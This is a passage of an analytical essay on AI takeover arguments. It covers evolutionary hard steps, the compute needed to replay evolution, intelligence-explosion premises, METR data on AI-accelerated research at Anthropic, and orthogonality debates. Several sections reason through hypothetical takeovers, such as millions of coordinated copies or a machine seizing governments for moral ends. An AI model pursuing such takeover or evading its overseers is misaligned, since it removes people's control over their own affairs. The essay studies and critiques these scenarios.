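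Mills and colleagues explain humans' late arrival by the history of oxygen on Earth. People need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's level of oxygen in the air to live anywhere long term, and the Earth has reliably had that much for only the last 9 per cent or so of its history. On this account, humans appeared fairly soon after the environment allowed it. If so, the long wait is little evidence that intelligence is hard to engineer, since computers don't need oxygen. Mills and colleagues present their account as a testable alternative to Carter's model, not a refutation of it.

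Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?* that each step might have waited for oxygen or something similar, but that this leaves two facts unexplained. The steps are spaced fairly evenly, with gaps about as long as the time the Earth has left, as Carter's model predicts. The universe also looks empty, which suggests that something on the way to a civilisation visible from far away is extremely unlikely. The spacing is weak evidence, because it rests on a handful of uncertain dates and, by Mills and colleagues' figures, the longest gaps are two to three times the shortest. The universe's apparent emptiness is better evidence that something is very unlikely, but that could be travel between the stars rather than intelligence.

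Researchers also disagree about how readily life begins. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, calculates odds of 13 to 1 that life starts quickly on planets like ours, using a recent estimate that the last common ancestor of all living things existed 4.2 billion years ago. He adds that such planets may be rare. Brewer and colleagues find that life could be very rare even if it started early on Earth. This dispute matters less for AI than the later steps in evolution do.

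### The cost of replaying evolution

Another problem with the argument from evolutionary algorithms is the amount of computing it requires. Shulman and Bostrom make a rough estimate by counting the neurons a simulation would have to include. There are about 10^19 insects, and if each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, that makes 10^24 neurons. They multiply this by ten to account for all other animals, which gives 10^25. Nervous systems have been evolving for somewhat less than a billion years, so to replay a billion years in one year, a computer would have to run 10^9 times faster than real time.

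The computation needed to simulate one neuron depends on how detailed the model is. A very simple model takes about 1,000 operations per simulated second, and a realistic electrical model takes about a million. The most detailed models take up to 10,000 times more than the electrical model, while models that treat neurons in groups may need a thousand times fewer operations per neuron than the simple one. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the replay would need a computer capable of 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second. The upper figure follows from their inputs, since 10^25 × 10^9 × 10^10 is 10^44. The lower figure seems to be a slip, because the inputs give 10^34 even at one operation per neuron per second.

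The fastest computer in 2012, Japan's K computer, performed about 10^16 floating-point operations per second. Shulman and Bostrom say that ordinary computers had recently taken about 6.7 years to become ten times more powerful. At that rate, a century of progress would raise the K computer's speed to about 10^31, which is still a thousand times less than 10^34.

AI companies have since moved much faster by building enormous data centres. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the world's largest, and put a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 7 per cent of its capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Huawei site has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, so Colossus 2 must have the power of about 1.2 million. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second at low precision, so Colossus 2 can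 perform about 2 × 10^21. The K computer's operations were more precise, so the two machines' figures aren't strictly comparable.

| Computer or task | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| K computer, 2012 | 10^16 |
| Colossus 2, 2026 | about 2 × 10^21 |
| Replaying evolution in a year, low estimate (corrected) | 10^34 |
| Replaying evolution in a year, high estimate | 10^44 |

The low estimate is still about five trillion times what Colossus 2 can do. Cottier (2026), in *Largest AI Data Center*, reports that the record for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, it would reach 10^34 in about 25 years. But Epoch AI also finds that the record for electrical power has doubled every ten months. If that continued for 25 years, a site that uses one gigawatt today would need more power than all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

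Training runs are no closer to this scale. A year at 10^34 operations per second comes to about 3 × 10^41 operations. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, the largest run in its list of key findings, took about 5 × 10^26, or roughly one 600-trillionth of that. It also says training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so newer systems have probably used more, but nowhere near enough to close the gap.

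Engineers could surely do better than simply replaying evolution. Much of natural selection was for traits other than intelligence, such as resistance to parasites, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal. Shulman and Bostrom say it is unclear whether avoiding such waste would cut the computation needed by a factor of 10^5, 10^10 or 10^25. A factor of 10^10 would lower the low estimate to 10^24, about 500 times the computing power of Colossus 2. With a factor of 10^25, a phone would be enough. But the estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' bodies and surroundings, and it assumes that one planet is enough. If intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10^1000, a faithful replay would almost certainly fail.

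### AI that didn't repeat evolution

AI companies have built highly capable systems without attempting any such replay. They train networks mainly by gradient descent, in which a program measures the error in the network's output, calculates how a small change to each of the network's billions of numbers would affect that error, and adjusts them all to reduce it. Natural selection gets less information from each failure, because a mouse that dies young leaves no record of which gene was at fault. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) calculates that one Microsoft site could train 23 systems the size of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, every month. That takes a lot of computing, but it is very few attempts compared with 10^19 insects.

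The networks also learn from human writing, which is a product of human evolution and several thousand years of culture. Their success therefore doesn't show that intelligence was easy to evolve. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) discusses the genetic code and symbolic language as possible bottlenecks in the history of life. If language was the step that needed extraordinary luck, engineers didn't have to repeat it, because billions of pages of text were already available.

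The evolutionary argument is now unnecessary for abilities that machines already have, as Shulman and Bostrom described. Engineers have built a machine that proves new theorems, so nobody needs to cite the human brain to show that they can. The argument still matters for abilities that machines lack, though its strength varies by ability. Suppose robots remain clumsy with unfamiliar objects. Crows and octopuses both handle objects skilfully, and their ancestors separated more than 500 million years ago, so evolving that skill probably didn't require a freak accident once nervous systems existed. This gives engineers some reason to expect that they can give robots the same skill.

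The missing ability may instead be one that only people have, such as carrying on a research programme for decades. Human brains show that this is possible in principle. But unless one accepts the self-indication assumption (SIA), the fact that it evolved here is very weak evidence of how hard it would be to build. The hard-steps model suggests that at most one very improbable event separates us from our last common ancestor with chimpanzees, but even one could be enough to stop engineers who had no better method than evolution's.

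## From human-level to superhuman machines

Step 4 is the claim that machines will go far beyond human level. Arguments for it often conflate three claims: that intelligence far above ours is possible, that machines will reach it, and that they will do so soon after matching us. A person could accept the first two and still think machines will take two centuries to get there, leaving plenty of time to prepare.

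### Room above human intelligence

The laws of physics presumably limit intelligence, but Chalmers sees little reason to think that people are close to the limit. He says it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach it recently. The human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and its nerves carry signals at no more than about 120 metres a second, but a data centre has none of these limits. Bostrom adds in *Superintelligence* that people are probably near the minimum intelligence needed to start a technological civilisation, because the first species to reach that minimum would start one before it became any more intelligent.

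Human talent is also spread across many people. Nobody is at once the world's best number theorist, surgeon and negotiator, so a machine that only equalled the best person in each field would be more capable overall than anyone who has ever lived.

The room for improvement varies by field, though. A child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and no superintelligence could do better. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) looks for similar limits on prediction, which he considers essential to intelligence. A system can improve its predictions by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions or collecting better data. But its calculations can't be more than perfectly accurate or run faster than its hardware allows, it has no intelligent way to choose its starting assumptions before seeing any data, and it can't collect data just by thinking.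 He concludes that a program can't improve itself very far by rewriting its own code. That is a fair point about a program without outside resources, but AI companies keep supplying their systems with new chips and data. Benthall also doesn't estimate how far existing systems are from these limits.

Chalmers also considers the possibility that human intelligence is a local peak, where every small change to the design makes it worse. He thinks this is unlikely, since a mind can vary in so many ways that some path upwards probably exists. Engineers can also jump to a very different design, which natural selection can't do. These are good reasons to think that superintelligence is possible in principle, but they don't show that people or machines will find a way to build it.

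### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

In his 1965 article, Good called a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design successors that were even better designers, resulting in an "intelligence explosion". He called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make" and predicted that it would exist by 2000.

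Chalmers's version uses three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

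Every line of the argument includes the qualification "absent defeaters", and "soon after" means within decades. The emulation and evolutionary arguments support the first premise. Chalmers calls the second the extension premise and the third the amplification premise.

Chalmers supports the extension premise by arguing that people will probably create AI by an extendible method, meaning one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction already produces human-level intelligence, but he observes that it isn't extendible, because getting better at conceiving children wouldn't make them geniuses. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, because a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning looks more promising, since engineers can improve the learning method or train the system for longer.

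Machine learning has proved extendible so far, but it might have stalled near human level, because networks learn largely from what people have written. Engineers now get past this limit partly through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. In mathematics, AI systems have solved problems that no person had solved. The extension premise is therefore well supported for work that computers can check, but less so for other work.

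The amplification premise is Good's argument in a stricter form. Suppose people build a machine somewhat more intelligent than themselves, and each machine can build another that exceeds it by at least the same margin. The series eventually reaches AI++. Chalmers says the crucial assumption is the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis only has to hold for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

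### What a 10 per cent gain leads to

Suppose that each generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, on some scale where such percentages are meaningful. After n generations, intelligence is 1.1ⁿ times its starting level, so it passes 100 times that level after 49 generations.

Now suppose that each gain is half the one before, as in Chalmers's example of 10 per cent, then 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent. The machines keep improving forever, but they never become more than about 21 per cent better than they were at the start, because the product 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 and so on never exceeds about 1.21.

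There are cases in between. If the first generation gains 10 per cent, the second gains half of that 10 per cent, the third gains a third of it, the fourth a quarter, and so on, the total has no upper limit. But a hundredfold gain takes about 60 billion billion generations, so growth without a limit can still be far too slow to matter.

Bostrom describes the same issue with an equation, in which the rate at which intelligence grows equals "optimization power" (the effort and skill applied to improving it) divided by "recalcitrance" (how strongly it resists improvement). Suppose that the machines do the research themselves, so that optimization power rises in step with their intelligence, and that they start by improving at a rate of 10 per cent a year. The outcome then depends on what happens to recalcitrance:

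| As machines become more intelligent, further improvement | Growth | Time to a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| gets easier in proportion | Hyperbolic | 9.9 years |
| stays equally hard | Exponential | 46 years |
| gets harder in proportion | Linear | 990 years |

Bostrom's model of an intelligence explosion assumes that improvement gets easier. Benthall points out that it might just as well get harder, because a system would make the easy discoveries first. In that case, he says, there would be no explosion.

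No philosophical premise determines which of these cases is true. A physicalist who accepts computationalism and thinks evolution produced the mind could consistently accept any row of the table.

Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with an example. He says the difference in design ability between Turing and an average human was fairly small, but it led to the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance". This is thin evidence, because it concerns a single moment when the subject was new and easy discoveries were plentiful. It is also better evidence about design ability than about intelligence, since some of Turing's contemporaries who didn't design computers may have been more intelligent than he was.

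Some people doubt that intelligence is one measurable thing. Chalmers replies that the argument needs only some ability that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about. But that link might fail. Machines could keep getting better at programming without getting better at winning over voters or commanding an army, so an explosion in programming ability would not necessarily make them more able to take over the world.

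### Thorstad's five objections

David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) makes the fullest case against rapid growth in machine intelligence. Thorstad, a philosopher, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. But he denies that anyone has given good reason to expect their intelligence to keep growing at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above ours.

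He begins with the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Fast growth is common, but it rarely continues through many orders of magnitude. In 1960, researchers fitted a hyperbolic curve to the world's population and found that the population would become infinite by 2026. Population growth has slowed since then, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. This is a strong objection to Bostrom's model, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. It is a weaker objection to the view of someone who expects machines to surpass the best humans over several decades and makes no prediction beyond that.

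Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can point out that chips kept improving because the industry kept increasing its research effort, and that if machines do the research, their effort will grow as they improve. Thorstad replies that machines will face the same difficulty because it lies in the problem, not the researcher. That is true, but it still matters whether their effort grows faster than the difficulty.

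Bottlenecks may also limit how much progress can speed up. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. New hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and nobody can suddenly build those thousands of times faster. This seems right, though research going ten times faster, even for a few years, would still be a huge change.

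Physical constraints are a further reason for doubt. Thorstad notes that the best circuits use transistors only about ten times the diameter of an atom, and that packing more of them together makes overheating harder to avoid. Existing chip designs may well be near their limits, though intelligence probably isn't, because a one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as fifty million human brains. But nobody yet knows how to build a computer as energy-efficient as a brain.

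His last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance.

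This objection depends heavily on how one measures performance. In chess, an extra 400 Elo points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in Elo is linear in rating points but exponential in the odds of winning. Chalmers similarly concedes that if his own argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. Lewis (2026) makes a more general argument in *General capability*. One degree Celsius is always the same amount of extra heat, but AI has no scale on which one more point always means the same amount of extra ability. A benchmark can show that one system is better than another without showing how much better. If Lewis is right, benchmarks can't establish whether intelligence grows linearly, as Thorstad argues, or exponentially, as his opponents argue.

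Thorstad challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that does show exponential growth. Researchers proposed one the following year.

### Longer tasks

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI systems. They then fit a curve for each system relating its chance of success to the time a human expert needs, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The system's time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

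Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly about software, now double about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. If this pace continued, time horizons would grow a hundredfold in two years.

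A machine with a 27-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours, however long the machine itself takes. A machine that can do tasks a hundred times longer isn't necessarily a hundred times more intelligent. Because the scale consists of tasks that people have done or could do, it shows how closely machines approach skilled people but provides little evidence of how far they could surpass them. New mathematical proofs are better evidence of that.

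METR's newer tests also include tasks that call for judgement, and AI systems do worse on those. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing good tests is part of AI research, so this weakness bears on whether AI systems could take over the work of improving AI.

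### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR has also tried to measure whether AI is already speeding up AI research, which is as close as anyone has come to testing Good's argument directly. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small METR team reviewed internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

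The main measurement uses a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI created to combine many benchmarks into one score. The index uses the pattern of results to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so it can compare models that didn't take all the same tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR includes models from other developers, the figure is 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

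"Twice as fast" has an exact meaning only if a point on the index represents the same improvement at the top as at the bottom, and Lewis denies that this is true of any such scale. If points near the top are easier to gain, steady progress will look like acceleration. The index also shows only how well models do on tests and how they rank, not whether a model would seek power or could run a government.

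METR's researchers tentatively attribute about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that they are confident it isn't explained by faster growth in training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model). Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the information could help other AI developers go faster.

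The result is relevant to the proportionality thesis but doesn't prove it. Progress could double in speed once and then continue steadily at the new rate, whereas an explosion requires the speed to keep increasing. Faster progress also doesn't make the present models dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low.

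### Whether computing power will be a bottleneck

Researchers need computers to test their ideas. If machines do most of the thinking, a shortage of computers for experiments could hold back the rest of the research.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses METR's estimate to infer how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Models improve partly because companies use more computing power to train them and partly because researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to account for half the progress. If the growth in computing power hasn't changed, better methods must arrive three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

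She then assumes that finding better methods takes equal parts labour and experiments:

research speed = √(labour × computing power).

If computing power stays the same, doubling research speed takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times because each new idea is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times. Cotra says her figure is very uncertain, and people are often poor judges of their own productivity. Her main conclusion is that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year.

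In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code a day as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this implies researchers' total output more than doubled, if the code is as good and as concise as it used to be. Kwa is giving a personal opinion, which some colleagues reject.

The code figure is also evidence about bottlenecks. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and every hour of other work needs a fixed amount of code. Even if coding became instant, the researcher could do only twice as much other work, and would need only twice as much code. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that the other work isn't a strict bottleneck. But it might also mean that much of the extra code is worth little. A reader replying to Kwa says they can test more product ideas, but find good ones "about as often as before".

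Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's findings rule out the strictest view, on which extra labour is useless without extra computing power, because progress has already doubled mostly through extra labour. He says they don't rule out a bottleneck that appears later. The table compares Cotra's formula with Thorstad's example of a process in which nine tenths of the work can speed up, keeping computing power fixed in both:

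| Labour speeds up by | Research speeds up by (Cotra's formula) | Research speeds up by (nine-tenths limit) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 5.3 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 9.9 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,000 times | 10 times |

When labour is ten times faster, research with a firm limit speeds up more than research without one, and the limit becomes obvious only later. So a company whose research has sped up only modestly can't easily tell whether that research has a firm limit.

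In light of METR's work, Davidson now strongly expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he had thought. He is only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow, and thinks it "could go either way". For progress to accelerate without more computing power, better models must provide more research labour, that labour must produce more research, and the research must improve the models by at least as much as before. He thinks the evidence for the first step has become much stronger, and the evidence for the other two only somewhat stronger.

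Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is more alarmed. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He stresses that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, though he accepts that some could still appear. Lorica reports that METR's finding covers only the next year. The finding is good evidence against an imminent limit on progress, but much weaker evidence that progress could continue through many orders of magnitude, which Thorstad doubts.

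Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle to superintelligence is that people will lack the motivation to build it or will deliberately try to prevent it. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, most of them thought the United States wouldn't block the research, for fear that a foreign power would build superintelligence first. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down in September 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was then improving its models about twice as fast as it had before.

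### Takeover without an explosion

In the takeover argument that Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made famous, nobody could stop the machine because an intelligence explosion would produce superintelligence so quickly that one system would overtake every rival. That system would become what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-maker for the whole world. But many slower and less capable systems might also be able to take control.

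Machines that are only as intelligent as people could still work faster, and their owners could copy them. Suppose a company ran a million copies of a system that works as well as a capable professional but ten times as fast. Running all 168 hours of the week, the copies would do as much work as 42 million people with 40-hour jobs, though none of them would be a superintelligence. Chalmers similarly says that a limited gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would have at least some of the effects of an explosion.

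Ordinary intelligence has often been enough to seize power. Army officers have overthrown many governments without being noticeably cleverer than the ministers they removed. They succeeded because enough soldiers obeyed them and few people resisted. But each coup affects only one country, and most military regimes eventually fall, so coups are only partial evidence that human-level machines could take lasting control of the world.

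Thorstad welcomes arguments that don't depend on an intelligence explosion, such as Carlsmith's, but says their proponents have more to prove. If powerful systems emerge slowly, rivals have time to compete with them and people have time to learn and respond. If the systems are less powerful, proponents have to show that hacking, money and influence would be enough for a catastrophe. He points out that even using every nuclear weapon to kill as many people as possible would probably fall far short of destroying humanity. And if the threat is distant, it may be better to leave the problem to later generations, who will be richer and know more.

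His point that only later generations will face capable systems has held up worst. He made it in 2024, and time horizons that double every few months make it much less likely. Davidson estimates that automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even without an intelligence explosion. The comparison with nuclear weapons is relevant to extinction, but not to a takeover that people survive. Machines might manage such a takeover if people relied on them to provide food, money and defence and had no way to take those jobs back.

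The point about time is harder to answer. A million copies are a threat only if they work together against people, and they aren't doing that if each one does what a different customer asks. Copies of one system share whatever faults its training gave them, so a harmful goal in one might be present in all. But its makers could discover that goal by studying a single copy, and they could use other companies' systems to watch for trouble. Someone who accepts all of Thorstad's objections to an intelligence explosion can still take takeover seriously, but has to explain how machines would take over after people had watched them for years.

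## Whether intelligence brings good values

If greater intelligence made machines morally better, people would have little reason to fear superintelligence. Step 6, the claim that some machines' goals will conflict with what people want, would be false of the machines most able to take control. People who worry about takeover usually answer with the orthogonality thesis, which implies that a machine could be highly intelligent and still have bad values.

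### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) holds that an agent with "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle have "more or less any final goal". A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His examples of possible final goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and making as many paperclips as possible. He writes "more or less" to allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

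The expected-utility model makes the thesis plausible because it separates an agent's credences from its utilities. Suppose a machine ranks a thousand public health plans by how many lives each would save. If someone reverses the sign of its utilities, the machine will use the same knowledge and skill to choose the deadliest plan.

This shows only that such a machine is possible in principle. It doesn't show that engineers could build a highly intelligent machine with any goal they liked, or that the training methods companies actually use are likely to produce machines with bad goals. Bostrom claims only that such machines are possible, and he says in a note that his thesis doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence a particular goal would be easy in practice. Readers often take him to mean more. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes the usual wording for suggesting that a highly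 intelligent system is about equally likely to have any set of motives, when defenders mean only that few combinations of intelligence and motives are impossible.

Philosophers can assess the claim about possibility by argument alone, but the other two claims depend on facts about engineering. Takeover requires bad goals to be likely in at least one machine, not in every machine. If companies train a hundred systems, and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of ending up with harmful goals, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one will have them. In reality, systems with similar training would tend to end up with similar goals, and one bad system among ninety-nine good ones might not manage to take over.

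*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes that intelligence and values are completely separate. That may be a fair point about what training is likely to produce, since a system that learns from human writing learns from sentences that express both knowledge and values. But it doesn't show that a very intelligent machine with terrible goals is impossible, and takeover doesn't require a goal as strange as making paperclips.

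### Hume, Kant and moral truth

A philosophical view would refute step 6 if it showed that a highly intelligent machine had to be good. Philosophers have disagreed about this since the eighteenth century. David Hume thought that reason can tell people how to get what they want but not what to want. He wrote that it wouldn't be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. On his view, learning that a pill would save a stranger's life gives you no motive to hand it over unless you already want something that doing so would achieve. If he was right, a machine could have any goal, however much it knew.

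Immanuel Kant thought that being rational requires acting morally. For example, someone who borrows money with no intention of repaying it relies on other people's trust in promises, and that trust would collapse if everyone did the same. The borrower therefore can't consistently want everyone to act that way. Kant concluded that a fully rational agent would be moral, which suggests that a perfectly rational machine would be too.

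Even if Kant was right, Bostrom can reply that his thesis is about intelligence, not rationality. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit considers this preference irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner. A post on the Oxford University Press blog (2015) similarly argues that even if all rational agents would come to share Kant's values, a machine with no conscious goals or plans might still be extremely good at getting results.

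Moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, isn't enough by itself to show that an intelligent AI would have good values. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if realism is correct, a future AI that was a genuine moral agent would adopt the objectively correct values whether or not its designers wanted it to. But an intelligent AI might not be a genuine moral agent, because knowing a truth doesn't generally make anyone care about it. A historian, for example, can know exactly what medieval law required without feeling any urge to obey it.

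Moral realism therefore has to be combined with two other claims, as Häggström (2021) points out in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. One is that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover the moral truth. The other, a strong form of moral internalism, is that any such agent who knew the moral truth would have to act on it. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

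Many specialists in the nature of morality accept moral realism or internalism but not both. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which Dung cites in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, 65 per cent of them accepted or leaned towards realism and 41 per cent towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower.

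Even if internalism is true, it may not make a superintelligence safe. On many versions, moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or rational in practical matters, and other motives can outweigh them. The strongest version says that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right must be motivated to do it. Dung tests this with an amoralist, such as a professor who writes excellent papers about ethics but doesn't care at all about acting morally. Strong internalists don't usually deny that such a professor could exist, but they say the professor uses moral words without making real moral judgements. Dung finds it "not comforting" that, by the same reasoning, a superintelligence that said killing was wrong and then killed everyone would not have made a sincere moral judgement.

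Someone who thinks the Tall Order might be true can still take takeover seriously. Suppose she gives moral realism a 65 per cent chance of being true. If it is true, she thinks a superintelligence would have a 90 per cent chance of discovering the moral truth, the discovery would have a 40 per cent chance of motivating it, and that motive would have a 50 per cent chance of outweighing all its others. The chance that all four claims are true is about 12 per cent. She should therefore lower her probability that a superintelligence would act on bad goals by about an eighth, which is unlikely to change whether she takes the risk seriously.

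A machine that acted on the moral truth might still act against human wishes. Häggström discusses a case from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. A perfectly moral machine might then turn all the matter it could reach, including people, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people would keep the Milky Way and the machine would convert the rest.

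A less exotic example is a machine that correctly concludes that factory farming is a terrible wrong. If the machine took permanent control of the world's governments to end the practice, and people objected, that would be a takeover however good its reasons. Dung says that if human extinction really were morally good, people probably ought not to resist it. Dung's point is a reason to ask whether every takeover would be bad, but not to think that takeover won't happen.

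### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard argument for AI risk is invalid. They restate it roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people wouldn't be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first it means general intelligence, which includes everything human minds can do, and in the second it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goals one has been given. If they are right, the argument is invalid because its premises are about different kinds of intelligence.

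Müller and Cannon don't think that using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout would save the argument. People can reflect on their goals and change them, so a machine with greater general intelligence should be able to do the same. A machine with only instrumental intelligence might never become dangerous. To threaten anyone, a chess program would have to realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out orders, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They then ask why a Go program intelligent enough to think of robbing a bank and bribing its opponent couldn't also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

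Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, but says it would seldom have a motive to change them. Suppose a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips considers protecting ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is how many paperclips each would lead to. Switching would normally lead to fewer, so it doesn't switch.

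He allows for exceptions. If a more powerful machine threatened to smash it unless it changed its goal, and offered to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it did, changing would be the best way to get paperclips. The Go program can understand that killing everyone would cause suffering or break the Ten Commandments, but preventing suffering and obeying the Commandments aren't among its goals.

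Häggström is right that the argument doesn't depend on two meanings of "intelligence". The first premise requires a machine that can plan better than people across many kinds of task, and a machine can do that without questioning its final goal. The example of the general also supports him, because she gives up the battle to win the war, and that flexibility doesn't show that she would ask whether the war was just.

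His reply is less convincing about what real machines would be like. He assumes the machine has one clear final goal and judges everything by it, and he admits this is partly circular, since the Tall Order would undermine the assumption. People seem to have many vague aims that they revise over time. He suggests this is a sign of confusion, but a system that learned from human writing might be just as confused. Müller and Cannon may therefore be right that such a machine would reconsider its goals. But they haven't shown that it would end up with better ones, since reflection makes some people kinder and others fanatical.

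Neither side establishes how large the risk is. Häggström concludes that the Tall Order is uncertain, so the risk is greater than zero, but that is true of almost any risk. His own estimate of roughly 10 per cent over the next century rests on arguments he makes elsewhere. Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly, and say the subject is worth investigating.

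### What language models understand

Many older warnings about AI describe machines that take their instructions too literally. In one of Russell's examples, people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone tumours to test millions of drugs at once. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad put a similar case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already far from the best. The model refused to infect anyone, because the aim was to save lives and not to cause needless harm.

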